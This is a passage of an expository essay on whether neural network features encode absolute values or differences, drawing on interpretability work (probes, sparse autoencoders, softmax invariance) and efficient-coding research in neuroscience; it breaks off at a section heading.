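# Do neural networks encode differences or absolute values? Relational features in interpretability

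## What it means for a feature to be absolute or relational

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output, largely by looking for features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is about dogs" or "this sentence is a question", that shows up inside the network as a recognisable pattern of numbers. Researchers usually name a feature after whatever is present in the input when the pattern appears. But some patterns may track a difference, such as a change from what came before, a distance from a typical case, or a comparison between two things. For example, a feature that seems to mean "hot" could mean "hotter than a moment ago", and on many inputs nobody could tell the two apart.

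A feature's label matters when people rely on it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) lists monitoring a network for a specific feature among the things a good set of features would allow. If a monitor used a feature labeled "this text is hostile" that really meant "this text has just turned hostile", it would fire at the first insult but not during the rest of the tirade.

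### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes a new list on. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list of numbers for the token at each position. Its layers process every position this way, and they move information between positions through attention, which mixes in weighted copies of information from other positions. The list at one layer and one position is an activation. It can be treated as a vector $x$, a point in a space that has one dimension for each number in the list and often thousands in total.

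"Feature" has no agreed definition. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, find three definitions in a single earlier paper: any function of the input, any property that people can interpret, and any property for which an infinitely large network would have a dedicated neuron. They prefer to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which exists whether or not any model represents it. On that definition, "how much warmer than yesterday" is as much a feature as "how warm". The formal concept doesn't favour absolute properties over relational ones, and that preference comes from the way people label the features they find.

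Most current work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions that add together. In Wattenberg and Viégas's notation,

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the present input. For a scene with a duck and a capybara, the activation would be the duck vector plus the capybara vector. An activation can hold more features than it has dimensions (researchers call this superposition) so long as most strengths are zero on any given input and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The strength of a feature is then roughly the inner product $\langle x, v_i \rangle$.

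*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, the claim that every feature is a direction. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, the claim that some features are directions, is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

The hypothesis does not specify what a feature strength of zero means. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and grow in intensity by scaling. He notes in passing that a bias, a constant vector added to everything, can shift the zero point of all features. So a strength of zero on a temperature feature might mean "no heat", "average heat" or "no change", with the same equation in each case.

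One of the two main tools for finding the directions is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen property from activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, plus a constant. Garg and colleagues point out that a linear probe cannot always read out a feature that is written linearly into an activation. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for a non-linear decoder to recover them all, but a linear decoder needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$.

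A probe finds only concepts that its maker chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a second network that reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the active directions, so most strengths come out at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls a direction that an SAE has learned a "latent" and a concept the model operates on a "feature". The distinction is useful because a latent may not correspond to a feature.

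Feature strengths in a standard SAE cannot be negative. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, observe that opposites such as dark and bright can therefore split into separate features. The same should happen to differences, because they have a sign. A change in temperature would appear in the dictionary as two features, "warming" and "cooling", and an analyst could easily treat them as unrelated.

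### Absolute and relational features

The strength of an absolute feature depends only on the value $q$ of some property of the current input. A relational feature's strength, $a$, depends on how $q$ compares with a reference $r$. For example, $a$ could be $q - r$, or the same difference with negative values set to zero.

The definitions suggest a test. If $r$ changes while $q$ is held fixed, a relational feature changes and an absolute one does not. If both shift by the same amount, the absolute feature changes, but a feature that measures their difference does not. What the test shows depends heavily on what $r$ is. This literature uses the word "difference" for four separate things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

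Some relational features represent what has changed from earlier in the same input, and these belong to a change code. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. From its activations they could read both the current board and which discs the latest move had flipped, which amounts to the difference between the previous board and the current one. The reference can also be a forecast based on the past instead of a single earlier value. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) split each activation into a part predictable from the preceding text, which serves as the reference, and a remainder.

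A feature can measure distance from a fixed reference or prototype, and sometimes the researcher supplies that reference. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) computes a coordinate for each activation by subtracting the mean activation over a set of reference prompts, projecting the result onto a direction that separates two instructions, and dividing by the standard deviation. A coordinate of 2 then means two standard deviations above the reference mean. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder similarly subtracts one learned constant vector from every activation before encoding it.

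*Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) applies the idea to single units. A common type of unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. People usually interpret this output as intensity, where a larger value means more of the pattern. But it could also measure closeness to a prototype, with the zero region on the far side of a decision boundary. The output values alone can't determine which interpretation is right.

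**Some relational features compare two items, or compare an item with the current point of view.** Both terms of the comparison are then in the input. OthelloGPT, for example, codes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by whether it is black or white. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies a toy transformer that copies ordered pairs of symbols. The model encodes the order in the relative strengths of its features, without a separate feature for order. In one SAE trained on this model, the strength of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first symbol than to the second. For 98% of latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Recording only whether the highly correlated latent was on or off would lose the comparison.

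Some comparisons need more than subtraction. *Learning to relate images* (Memisevic, 2011) considers how a unit could detect that one image is a shifted copy of another, whatever the images show. Multiplying evidence from the two images works better than adding it, because a strong match to either image alone raises the sum. If we multiply every pixel in one row of black-and-white pixels by every pixel in another, each entry in the resulting grid is 1 only if both pixels are on. Entries of 1 along the main diagonal are evidence that the rows are identical, and those along a neighbouring diagonal are evidence of a shift by one pixel. A unit that sums the entries along one diagonal responds much more to the shift than to the content of the images.

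**Difference between two separate inputs that an analyst pairs.** *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two descriptions of spectacles, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each mentions five concepts, three of which differ between the two. The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and trains an SAE on such difference vectors. The concept shift is the set of concepts that changed, with the size of each change.

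A difference between the activations of two texts is the kind of difference most likely to mislead. The network processes the texts in separate runs, and neither run contains the difference, which only the analyst computes. If activations are sums of only absolute features, subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels the features they share and leaves the rest. Joshi and colleagues use this to derive their linear relation between difference vectors and concept shifts. A network with no relational features would therefore produce a clean difference vector.

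### Four temperatures, three codes

Take four hourly temperatures: 20, 21, 21 and 25 degrees. Their mean is 21.75.

| Hour | Level | Change from the hour before | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | none | −1.75 |
| 2 | 21 | +1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 25 | +4 | +3.25 |

The levels can be rebuilt from the first value and the changes with a running sum: 20, then 20 + 1 = 21, then 21 + 0 = 21, then 21 + 4 = 25. Subtracting each level from the next gives the changes, so over the whole sequence the level code and the change code carry the same information.

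The distances are even easier to convert, since each is the level minus 21.75. While this reference stays constant, the feature's strength depends only on the current temperature, so the feature counts as both absolute and relational, and a linear probe for the level will give the distance once its constant term is adjusted. The relational description adds information only if the feature's strength changes slope at the reference or the reference moves. A feature with strength $|q - 21.75|$ changes slope there. It is strong for both cold and hot hours, so "unusual temperature" would be a better name for it than "warm". The reference may move if a model reads the hours in order, because it cannot compute at hour 2 a mean that includes hour 4. It could use a typical value learned in training, which is constant, or the mean so far, which changes from 20 to 20.5, 20.67 and then 21.75.

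Two representations can carry the same information but differ in how useful they are. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information in Shannon's sense, since unlimited computation turns one into the other, but the plain text is far more useful to any realistic reader. Their measure is how much the best predictor in a fixed family improves when given the data. If the family consists of linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, the measure reduces to variance explained, the score researchers commonly report for a linear probe. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) applies the same idea inside a network, where information is usable if the later layers can easily extract it.

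A second limitation is that the equivalence holds only for the sequence as a whole, while a network computes with one activation at a time. An entry of +4 alone could mean a rise from 21 to 25 or from 0 to 4. If the activation at hour 4 held only the change, the level would be absent from it, not just hard to read, and the network would have to collect the level from other positions.

### What is left to dispute

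Information alone doesn't determine whether a network stores levels or changes, but three narrower questions have answers: which quantity a linear probe can read at a single position, which quantity gives the sparser description, and which quantity the network uses in later computation.

According to Lee and colleagues, a testable claim that a feature is readable must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The claim holds if some linear probe has an average error below a stated tolerance. By this standard, a difference can count as readable even when the network stores only the two values being compared. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each position a transformed copy of what the previous position held, giving $x_t + A x_{t-1}$. If $v$ is the direction for temperature, the current temperature is stored along $v$ and the previous one along $Av$.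 A linear probe can subtract the second from the first to recover the change. A result is more informative when a probe for one quantity succeeds and a probe for its rival fails at the same place. In OthelloGPT, for example, linear probes did well on ownership and much worse on colour.

Recovering levels from changes also takes computation. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer cannot loop, so applying the flips one move at a time would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60, and OthelloGPT has only eight. Plain sums need fewer layers because attention can average over positions in one step. If we enter the first temperature as a change from zero, the changes 20, 1, 0 and 4 average 6.25. The network must then multiply by the number of hours to get the final temperature, 25, so it also needs a count.

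The efficiency argument for coding changes rests on sparsity, since a steady day produces a column of zeros. Within a single activation, the benefit is less obvious. Suppose an activation holds two on/off facts, "warm now" and "warm an hour ago". A dictionary with one direction for each needs two active features on a steadily warm day and one when the weather has just turned warm. If we replace "warm an hour ago" with two change features, "warming" and "cooling", the steady day needs one active feature and the turn needs two. Both dictionaries describe the same activations perfectly, and which is sparser on average depends on how often the weather turns, so sparsity reflects the data as much as the network.

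Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that the choice is sometimes forced. They describe a dictionary by its size and by its description length, the largest number of features any one input needs. Someone who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by coining "sidewalktree", but would then need "nosidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. Their theorem generalises this. If a sparse dictionary describes the activations exactly, no other dictionary has a shorter description length, and any smaller dictionary has one at least twice as long. The theorem assumes that the inputs include every combination of features at the full description length, over a range of strengths, and two on/off facts about the weather fall well short of that. They also found that about 70% of the features in SAEs of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five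 larger SAEs they trained, up to 131,072 latents. This is decent evidence that sparse dictionaries pick up something stable, at least in the two embedding models they tested.

Use is the most demanding standard, and the only one that concerns what the network does. A probe can read information that plays no part in the output, so researchers test for use by editing the activation during a run and checking whether the output changes as the proposed meaning predicts. In the symbol-copying model, scaling the graded latent swapped the order of the output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active. But some edits can't distinguish an absolute feature from a relational one. Raising "warm an hour ago" alone also lowers the change in temperature, so a response to that edit fits either account. Researchers can separate the two by raising the past and present temperatures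 by the same amount. If the output stays the same, the later layers are using only the difference.

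## Why efficient coding favours changes, and when it does not

The argument for coding changes is much older than interpretability. It comes from telephone engineering, where companies pay for bandwidth, and from neuroscience, where every nerve impulse uses energy. If most of a signal repeats what came just before, sending only what is new takes less bandwidth or energy. The efficient coding hypothesis applies this idea to the senses. It holds that sensory systems encode their input with as few resources as possible while losing little information.

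### Redundancy in the senses

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy, the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. The channel here is a bundle of nerve fibres, each of which either fires or stays silent in any short interval. The most economical code represents the most common message with the fewest impulses and the rarest message with the most. A rare message may then need more impulses than it did before recoding, but the average number per message falls.

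Barlow works through the smallest case, with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Both inputs fire rarely, and B hardly ever fires without A. Here is the resulting code, with made-up frequencies:

| Inputs that fire | Times in 100 | Outputs that fire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | Neither |
| A and B | 10 | Y |
| A only | 9 | X |
| B only | 1 | X and Y |

The inputs use 30 impulses and the outputs use 21, with no loss of information. X fires exactly when A and B differ, so, as Barlow points out, its response to either input alone would not explain it. Y fires exactly when B does. The code that uses the fewest impulses for these two inputs has one relational output, X, and one absolute output, Y.

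For changes over time, Barlow suggests taking a long exposure of a scene and developing the negative. Seen through the negative, the scene is uniform grey except where something has changed. The reference is the average over the whole exposure rather than the previous instant. Barlow also notes that such a code would hinder control of the pupil, which adjusts to the average amount of light, because the code tends to subtract that average.

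The hypothesis has fared best in the retina, where the optic nerve is an obvious bottleneck. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, estimate that the human eye has about 100 million light receptors and the optic nerve about a million fibres. Neighbouring receptors usually receive similar light, so their signals are highly redundant. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) analysed inhibition in the retina as a way of removing this redundancy, and presented their account as satisfying Barlow's hypothesis. Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii summarise the account as one in which inhibitory connections subtract a linear prediction computed from nearby receptors.

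The same principle applies over time. Price and Gavornik describe the retina's output cells as computing the difference between the recent past and the present, so they respond weakly to constant light and strongly to a sudden change. But this subtraction covers only about 30 to 300 milliseconds, so slower regularities in the scene still reach the cortex.

### What subtraction saves

Suppose a signal has a mean of zero, a variance of $s^2$, and a correlation of $r$ between neighbouring samples. The difference between one sample and the last has variance

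$$\operatorname{Var}(x_t - x_{t-1}) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2(1-r)s^2.$$

Subtracting the whole of the previous value is rarely the best choice. If we subtract $a x_{t-1}$ instead, the variance is $(1 + a^2 - 2ar)s^2$, which is smallest when $a = r$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_t - r x_{t-1}) = (1-r^2)s^2.$$

At a fixed precision, halving the spread of a signal saves one bit per sample, because there are half as many values to tell apart. The saving in bits is therefore half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new.

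| Correlation $r$ | Variance of the plain difference | Variance of the prediction error | Bits saved per sample by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $0.10s^2$ | $0.0975s^2$ | 1.68 |
| 0.8 | $0.40s^2$ | $0.36s^2$ | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | $1.00s^2$ | $0.75s^2$ | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | $1.60s^2$ | $0.96s^2$ | 0.03 |

At $r = 0.95$ the prediction error has 9.75% of the original variance, which saves about 1.7 bits per sample, and the plain difference does almost as well. At $r = 0.5$ the plain difference has the same variance as the signal, and at lower $r$ it has a larger one. The error of the best linear prediction never has a larger variance than the signal, because $a$ can shrink towards zero. So efficient coding favours prediction errors in general, but plain changes only when a signal varies slowly.

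A change can also be more predictable than staying the same. Elias proposed predictive coding for telecommunications in 1955, and Price and Gavornik illustrate it with messages written in four letters, A, B, C and D. Every letter is equally common, but 70% of the time the next letter is the next one in the cycle (A follows D), and each of the other three possibilities has a 10% chance. A code that ignores the order needs 2 bits per letter. Their code needs 1.5 on average, against a theoretical minimum of 1.36. It uses the codeword 0 for one step forward in the cycle, 10 for the same letter again, and 110 and 111 for two and three steps. A repeated letter therefore takes two bits and the expected step takes one, because repeats are less likely in these messages.

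### What a change code costs

The four-letter code also has the drawbacks of any change code. The codeword 0 means B after an A and C after a B, so it doesn't identify a letter on its own. The receiver has to store the previous letter. If it starts from B when the sender started from A, it will decode every later letter one step too far along the cycle, even if the rest of the message arrives without errors.

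When the signal is a quantity, small errors accumulate. If each plain change arrives with an independent error of variance $e^2$, the running total after $n$ changes has an error of variance $ne^2$. Subtracting only $r$ times the previous value limits this accumulation, because each old error is then multiplied by $r$ at every step. The error variance levels off at $e^2/(1-r^2)$, which is about $10e^2$ when $r = 0.95$. Engineers can keep rounding errors from building up by having the sender subtract the receiver's reconstruction rather than the true previous value. Transmission errors still carry over to later values.

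The factor of about ten is the same factor by which prediction reduced the signal's variance. If the noise on the line is fixed, the sender has made the signal ten times smaller in variance and the receiver recovers a level with ten times the error variance. So a smaller signal costs less, but it is also easier to corrupt. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy–Information Trade-off Induces Continuous and Discontinuous Phase Transitions in Lateral Predictive Coding*, build this conflict into a model in which units subtract predictions from one another's input. They minimise

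$$F = E - TS,$$

where $E$ is the mean sum of squared activities, $S$ measures how well the outputs keep different inputs apart, and $T$ sets the balance. When $T$ is low, the best network is one that saves energy. When $T$ is high, it is one that withstands noise.

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) retracted part of his original argument. He still held that animals must discover the redundancy in their input, but no longer that brains compress it away. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has roughly a billion neurons, so capacity seems to grow along the pathway. Compressed codes are also bad for learning. To learn that an event predicts a reward, an animal has to estimate how often it occurs, which is difficult if every neuron helps code many different events. Ten on/off units can distinguish about 1,000 events,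 but in Barlow's simpler model it takes about 1,000 units to count reliably how often each one occurs.

Barlow also rejects the idea that early vision discards steady signals. Separate nerve fibres often carry the slow and fast parts of the input. The part of the 1961 proposal that remains is that the code uses few active neurons, rather than few neurons in total. A code can do this without encoding any changes, for instance if each neuron stands for one rare object.

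Direct access to the absolute level matters most when a task depends on remembering it. In *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks*, N'dri, Gebhardt and colleagues (2024) conclude that suppressing predictable activity can make it more efficient to represent stimuli, but not to perform tasks that resemble working memory. They argue that judging a code's efficiency requires knowing what it is for.

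### Predictive coding also stores the current state

"Predictive coding" originally meant the kind of subtraction described so far. Since Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex, it has usually meant something richer. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, set out how that model works. Each level has an estimate, $r$, of the hidden causes of its input, such as edges or parts of objects. (This $r$ is a list of activities, not the correlation above.) Connections running down the hierarchy carry predictions of the activity below, and connections running up carry the errors. In the simplest linear version, leaving out the terms for prior beliefs and higher levels, the estimate changes at each step by

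$$r \leftarrow r + k\,U^\top (I - Ur),$$

where $I$ is the input, $Ur$ is the prediction, and $k$ sets the speed of correction.

In an example with a single temperature, $U = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the estimate is 21 degrees when the temperature jumps to 25. The error is 4, so the estimate moves to 23. The next error is 2, which moves the estimate to 24, and the one after that moves it to 24.5. After a few more steps, the error unit's activity is close to zero, while the state unit stays close to 25. A probe would recover the temperature level from the state unit, but only the prediction error from the error unit.

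Predictive coding therefore doesn't imply that a network encodes only changes, because the network needs the state to compute the prediction and the prediction to compute the error. Finding an absolute feature is not evidence against predictive coding, and finding a few error-like features doesn't show that the network has stopped representing absolute values.

Recordings from the cortex fit this mixed picture, though they are hard to interpret. Price and Gavornik describe experiments in which mice ran through a virtual environment and 10–20% of the recorded neurons in the first visual area responded to disruptions of the expected visual flow, such as a sudden halt. Another group argued that ordinary preferences, such as for lines of a certain orientation, could explain these responses. The first group replied that the responses were at least twice as large when the mouse's own running controlled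 the scene as when it didn't. Fatigue also makes such recordings hard to interpret. If a neuron responds strongly to stimulus A after a run of Bs, A may have violated a prediction, or the neurons for A may have had time to recover.

### Networks trained to use little energy

Rao and Ballard built the division between state and error units into their model. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether a similar division would arise from an energy budget alone. They used recurrent networks, which feed their own previous outputs back in at each time step. Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit. The digits came in numerical order from a random starting point, with 0 after 9 and ten images in a sequence. At each step the network computed

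$$a_t = Wh_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_t = \max(0, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the image, $h_t$ is the list of outputs and $a_t$ is the total drive to each unit. Training adjusted only the recurrent weights $W$, so a network couldn't save energy by ignoring its input. The only objective was to make the average absolute value of $a_t$ as small as possible.

Ali and colleagues trained ten such networks and measured energy as a weighted sum, with one third of the weight on the units' outputs and two thirds on transmission across the connections. They also trained comparison networks to minimise only their outputs. These were less active but used much more energy overall, because they silenced their units with very strong inhibitory connections.

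The networks trained on total drive learned to inhibit the pixels of the digit that was due next, and the inhibition became more precise as the sequence went on. On average, about 552 of the 784 units behaved as error units, whose response changed when a digit appeared out of order. About 17 behaved as prediction units, whose drive differed consistently from zero for at least one digit. When Ali and colleagues silenced the prediction units, the network's prediction stayed close to the median of all the digit images, and energy use stopped falling after the first step or so. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. The prediction units, though very few, were therefore gathering evidence about the current position in the sequence, and the rest of the network depended on them for precise predictions.

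They repeated the experiment with colour photographs in a fixed order of categories. Networks of 3,072 units developed only about 2 prediction units and 179 error units on average, and the number of error units varied widely between networks. Silencing the prediction units again raised energy use.

Part of this result follows from the set-up. Because $a_t$ is the sum of the recurrent drive and the input, its absolute value is smallest when the recurrent drive cancels the input. Minimising this energy therefore amounts to predicting the next image, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. The division into prediction and error units is better evidence, since the objective did not require it. But the networks had no other task, and no output depended on which digit was shown, so the experiment can't show how much of the current state a network would keep if it had to use that state for something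 else.

Later work supports the idea that suppressing predictable input requires a good record of the current state. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, trained a recurrent network on the patches of a scene that a moving eye would see and on signals about the eye's movements. They penalised total drive, as Ali and colleagues had done. The network learned to inhibit the patch due next, which relied on converting eye-centred coordinates into positions within the image. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, extended the approach to units that communicate in brief spikes, as neurons do.

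Pressure to save energy can also produce a plain feature detector. Huang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Discontinuous phase transitions of feature detection in lateral predictive coding*, gave a 36-unit model an input with uncorrelated channels. One direction in the input carried a feature that was absent 70% of the time, and the others carried random noise with the same variance. The model's energy was the sum of absolute activities. In the best networks at low energy, one unit responded strongly to the feature and the others hardly responded to it. With no correlation to subtract, these networks saved energy by giving the feature its own unit.

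N'dri and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether predictive coding saves energy in a real brain. Error signals may take little energy to send, but the brain also has to compute the predictions. If it does so by Bayesian inference, the amount of computation can be enormous, because such inference is intractable in general, even when approximated. The energy measure that Ali and colleagues used covers activity and transmission but not, for example, the upkeep of long connections.

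### Whether the argument transfers to transformers

Ordinary training reduces a transformer's error in predicting the next token and often adds a small penalty on the weights, but usually none on the activations. Standard hardware also does the same work to multiply by zero as to multiply by five. A transformer can therefore keep large, predictable numbers in its activations without a direct penalty or extra computation. It seems to do so, since Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding text predicts a good part of each activation, and a fully efficient code would have removed that part.

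The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) penalizes feature activity, but it shapes only the SAE's dictionary, because the network was already trained without it. A standard SAE also encodes each activation separately, so it can't reduce the penalty by subtracting the previous activation.

The argument from the optic nerve depends on a narrow channel, a constraint that attention largely removes in transformers. Each position can use activations from earlier positions in the context, so no single vector has to hold all the earlier information. This weakens the case for compression, but it also makes a code based on changes easier to use. The original level is already stored at an earlier position, so the model can retrieve it through attention instead of adding up a long series of changes. A position could therefore leave out whatever an earlier position already contains.

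How much an efficient code can leave out depends on what the model has to predict. In a long French text, the language is new information only at the start, so a pure change code would mark it there and then record nothing about it for thousands of tokens. But the model predicts the next token at every position, and nearly all of those predictions depend on the text being in French. By the final layer, the model needs that information at each position, whether in a separate feature or already built into the scores for the next token. A change code could still be useful in earlier layers if attention retrieved the language later, though this would take up attention that the model could use for something else.

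The limited number of dimensions may restore part of the efficiency argument. Features in superposition interfere with one another. If we read feature $j$ by taking an inner product with its direction, we get

$$\langle x, v_j \rangle = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \langle v_i, v_j \rangle.$$

The sum on the right is interference. If the directions are random in $d$ dimensions, the inner product of each pair has mean zero and variance $1/d$, so the interference has variance $\sum_{i \neq j} a_i^2/d$. Each active feature adds noise to the reading of every other feature, with variance proportional to its squared strength. Apart from the factor of $1/d$, this is the same kind of penalty as the energy $E$ in the 2024 model by Huang and colleagues, although here it comes from crowding.

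For example, 50 active features of strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions give interference with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If 30 of them only repeat information from earlier positions, removing them reduces this to about 0.14. Under the bound from Garg and colleagues, going from 40 to 20 active features out of 100,000 also lowers the minimum number of dimensions for a linear readout by a factor of about three, ignoring constants.

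This pressure is probably weaker than a real energy budget. Trained directions aren't random, and a network can place a common, long-lasting feature nearly at right angles to the features that often appear with it. Later layers can also correct for interference from features they can read. Crowding gets worse with more active features, whether they code levels or changes, and as in the earlier weather example, which code has fewer active features depends on how often the property changes. Crowding therefore makes a change code most plausible for properties that stay the same over long stretches and affect the next token mainly when they change.

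## Which absolute quantities a network's arithmetic and training leave open

Even without pressure to save activity, a transformer's arithmetic could make some absolute codes meaningless. If a network makes the same predictions whatever value a quantity has, training can't give that value a meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this idea into a rule. If changing a network's weights can change an internal quantity while leaving the outputs the same for every input, that quantity is a property of the particular choice of weights, not of the function the network computes.

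### Softmax ignores a constant added to every score

A language model computes a score $\ell_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If we add the same constant $c$ to every score, it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_y + c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{\ell_y}}{e^c \sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

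Token scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the other scores. The difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

The usual training loss is the negative log probability of the true next token, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it either. Its gradient is $p_j - 1$ for the true token's score and $p_j$ for every other score, where $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to token $j$. These gradients sum to zero, so the loss doesn't push the average score up or down.

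In practice the average score drifts anyway. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Adam rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so the steps no longer cancel. The drift causes trouble because computers round large numbers more coarsely. For example, when one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have 128, the first token has a probability of 0.142. If rounding turns 128.5 into 128, the probability drops to 0.091.

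Their remedy removes the scores' shared level after every training step, which leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. They tested it on models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. At high learning rates, training without the remedy broke down first, while training with it had no serious instability. For the largest model, the loss averaged 0.412 above that of the best learning rate without the remedy, and 0.061 above it with the remedy. The models therefore trained better without the absolute level of the scores.

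Some developers fix the overall level of the scores to keep training stable. One common method, z-loss, adds a penalty of $10^{-4}(\log Z)^2$ to the loss, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores. The penalty is about 0.0006 for the scores 2, 1 and 0, but about 1.05 for 102, 101 and 100. If it keeps $\log Z$ near zero, each raw score is close to the logarithm of its token's probability and can be interpreted without comparing it to the other scores.

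The language model Gemma 2 replaces each score $\ell$ with $30\tanh(\ell/30)$ before the softmax. This shrinks the gap between scores of 20 and 10 to about 7.8, and the gap between 40 and 30 to about 3.3. Adding a constant to every score before this step would therefore change the probabilities, so whether they stay the same under such a shift depends on the model's design.

### Output vectors have no fixed origin

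A token's score is the inner product $\ell_y = \lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)$, where the context vector $\lambda(x)$ is the network's final activation for the text $x$ and the output vector $\gamma(y)$ is a learned vector for the token $y$. Adding a vector $\beta$ to every output vector changes every score by $\lambda(x)^\top\beta$, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Training therefore determines the output vectors only up to a shared offset.

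Suppose the context vector is $(2, 1)$ and the vocabulary has three words. The offset here is $(-3, 0)$:

| Word | Output vector | Score | Vector after the offset | Score after the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (3, 0) | 6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| warm | (2, 1) | 5 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| cold | (0, 1) | 1 | (−3, 1) | −5 |

The gaps between scores don't change, so the predictions don't either. But "hot" was the longest vector and is now the zero vector, and the cosine similarity of "warm" and "cold" (the cosine of the angle between them) has risen from 0.45 to 0.89. We can't learn anything about the predictions from the length of an output vector, or from the angle between two of them, until someone chooses an origin. The difference between "warm" and "cold" is $(2, 0)$ in both versions.

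In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) make the choice of origin explicit by picking an arbitrary token as a pivot and subtracting its output vector from all the others, as the offset in the table does with "hot". The predictions depend only on the inner products of the context vectors with these differences.

Context vectors can't be shifted as freely. If we add $(0, 1)$ to the context vector in the example, the original output vectors give scores of 6, 6 and 2, so "hot" and "warm" are now equally likely. A context vector of zero makes every token equally likely. Marconato and colleagues consider models whose context vectors, and whose differences between output vectors, span the whole space. If two such models have the same dimension and make the same predictions, an invertible linear map takes one model's context vectors to the other's. Linear maps send zero to zero,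 so the origin stays in place. If the differences between output vectors don't span the space, shifting the context vector at right angles to all of them doesn't change the predictions.

The linear map adds a further ambiguity. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$ leaves all the scores unchanged, but it can alter lengths and angles, including those of differences. Differences that are parallel, as the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" may be, remain parallel. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

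Attention layers inside the network also use softmax. It turns the inner products between the current position's query vector and the key vectors of earlier positions into weights. In the simplest form of attention, adding the same vector to every key changes all of these inner products equally, so the weights depend only on differences between keys. But many current models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, and a constant vector added to the keys before this rotation no longer cancels.

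A model that uses the same vectors for its input and output tokens is another exception. Adding an offset to its output vectors would also change what enters the first layer, so the rest of the network would have to compensate.

### Concepts defined by pairs that differ in one respect

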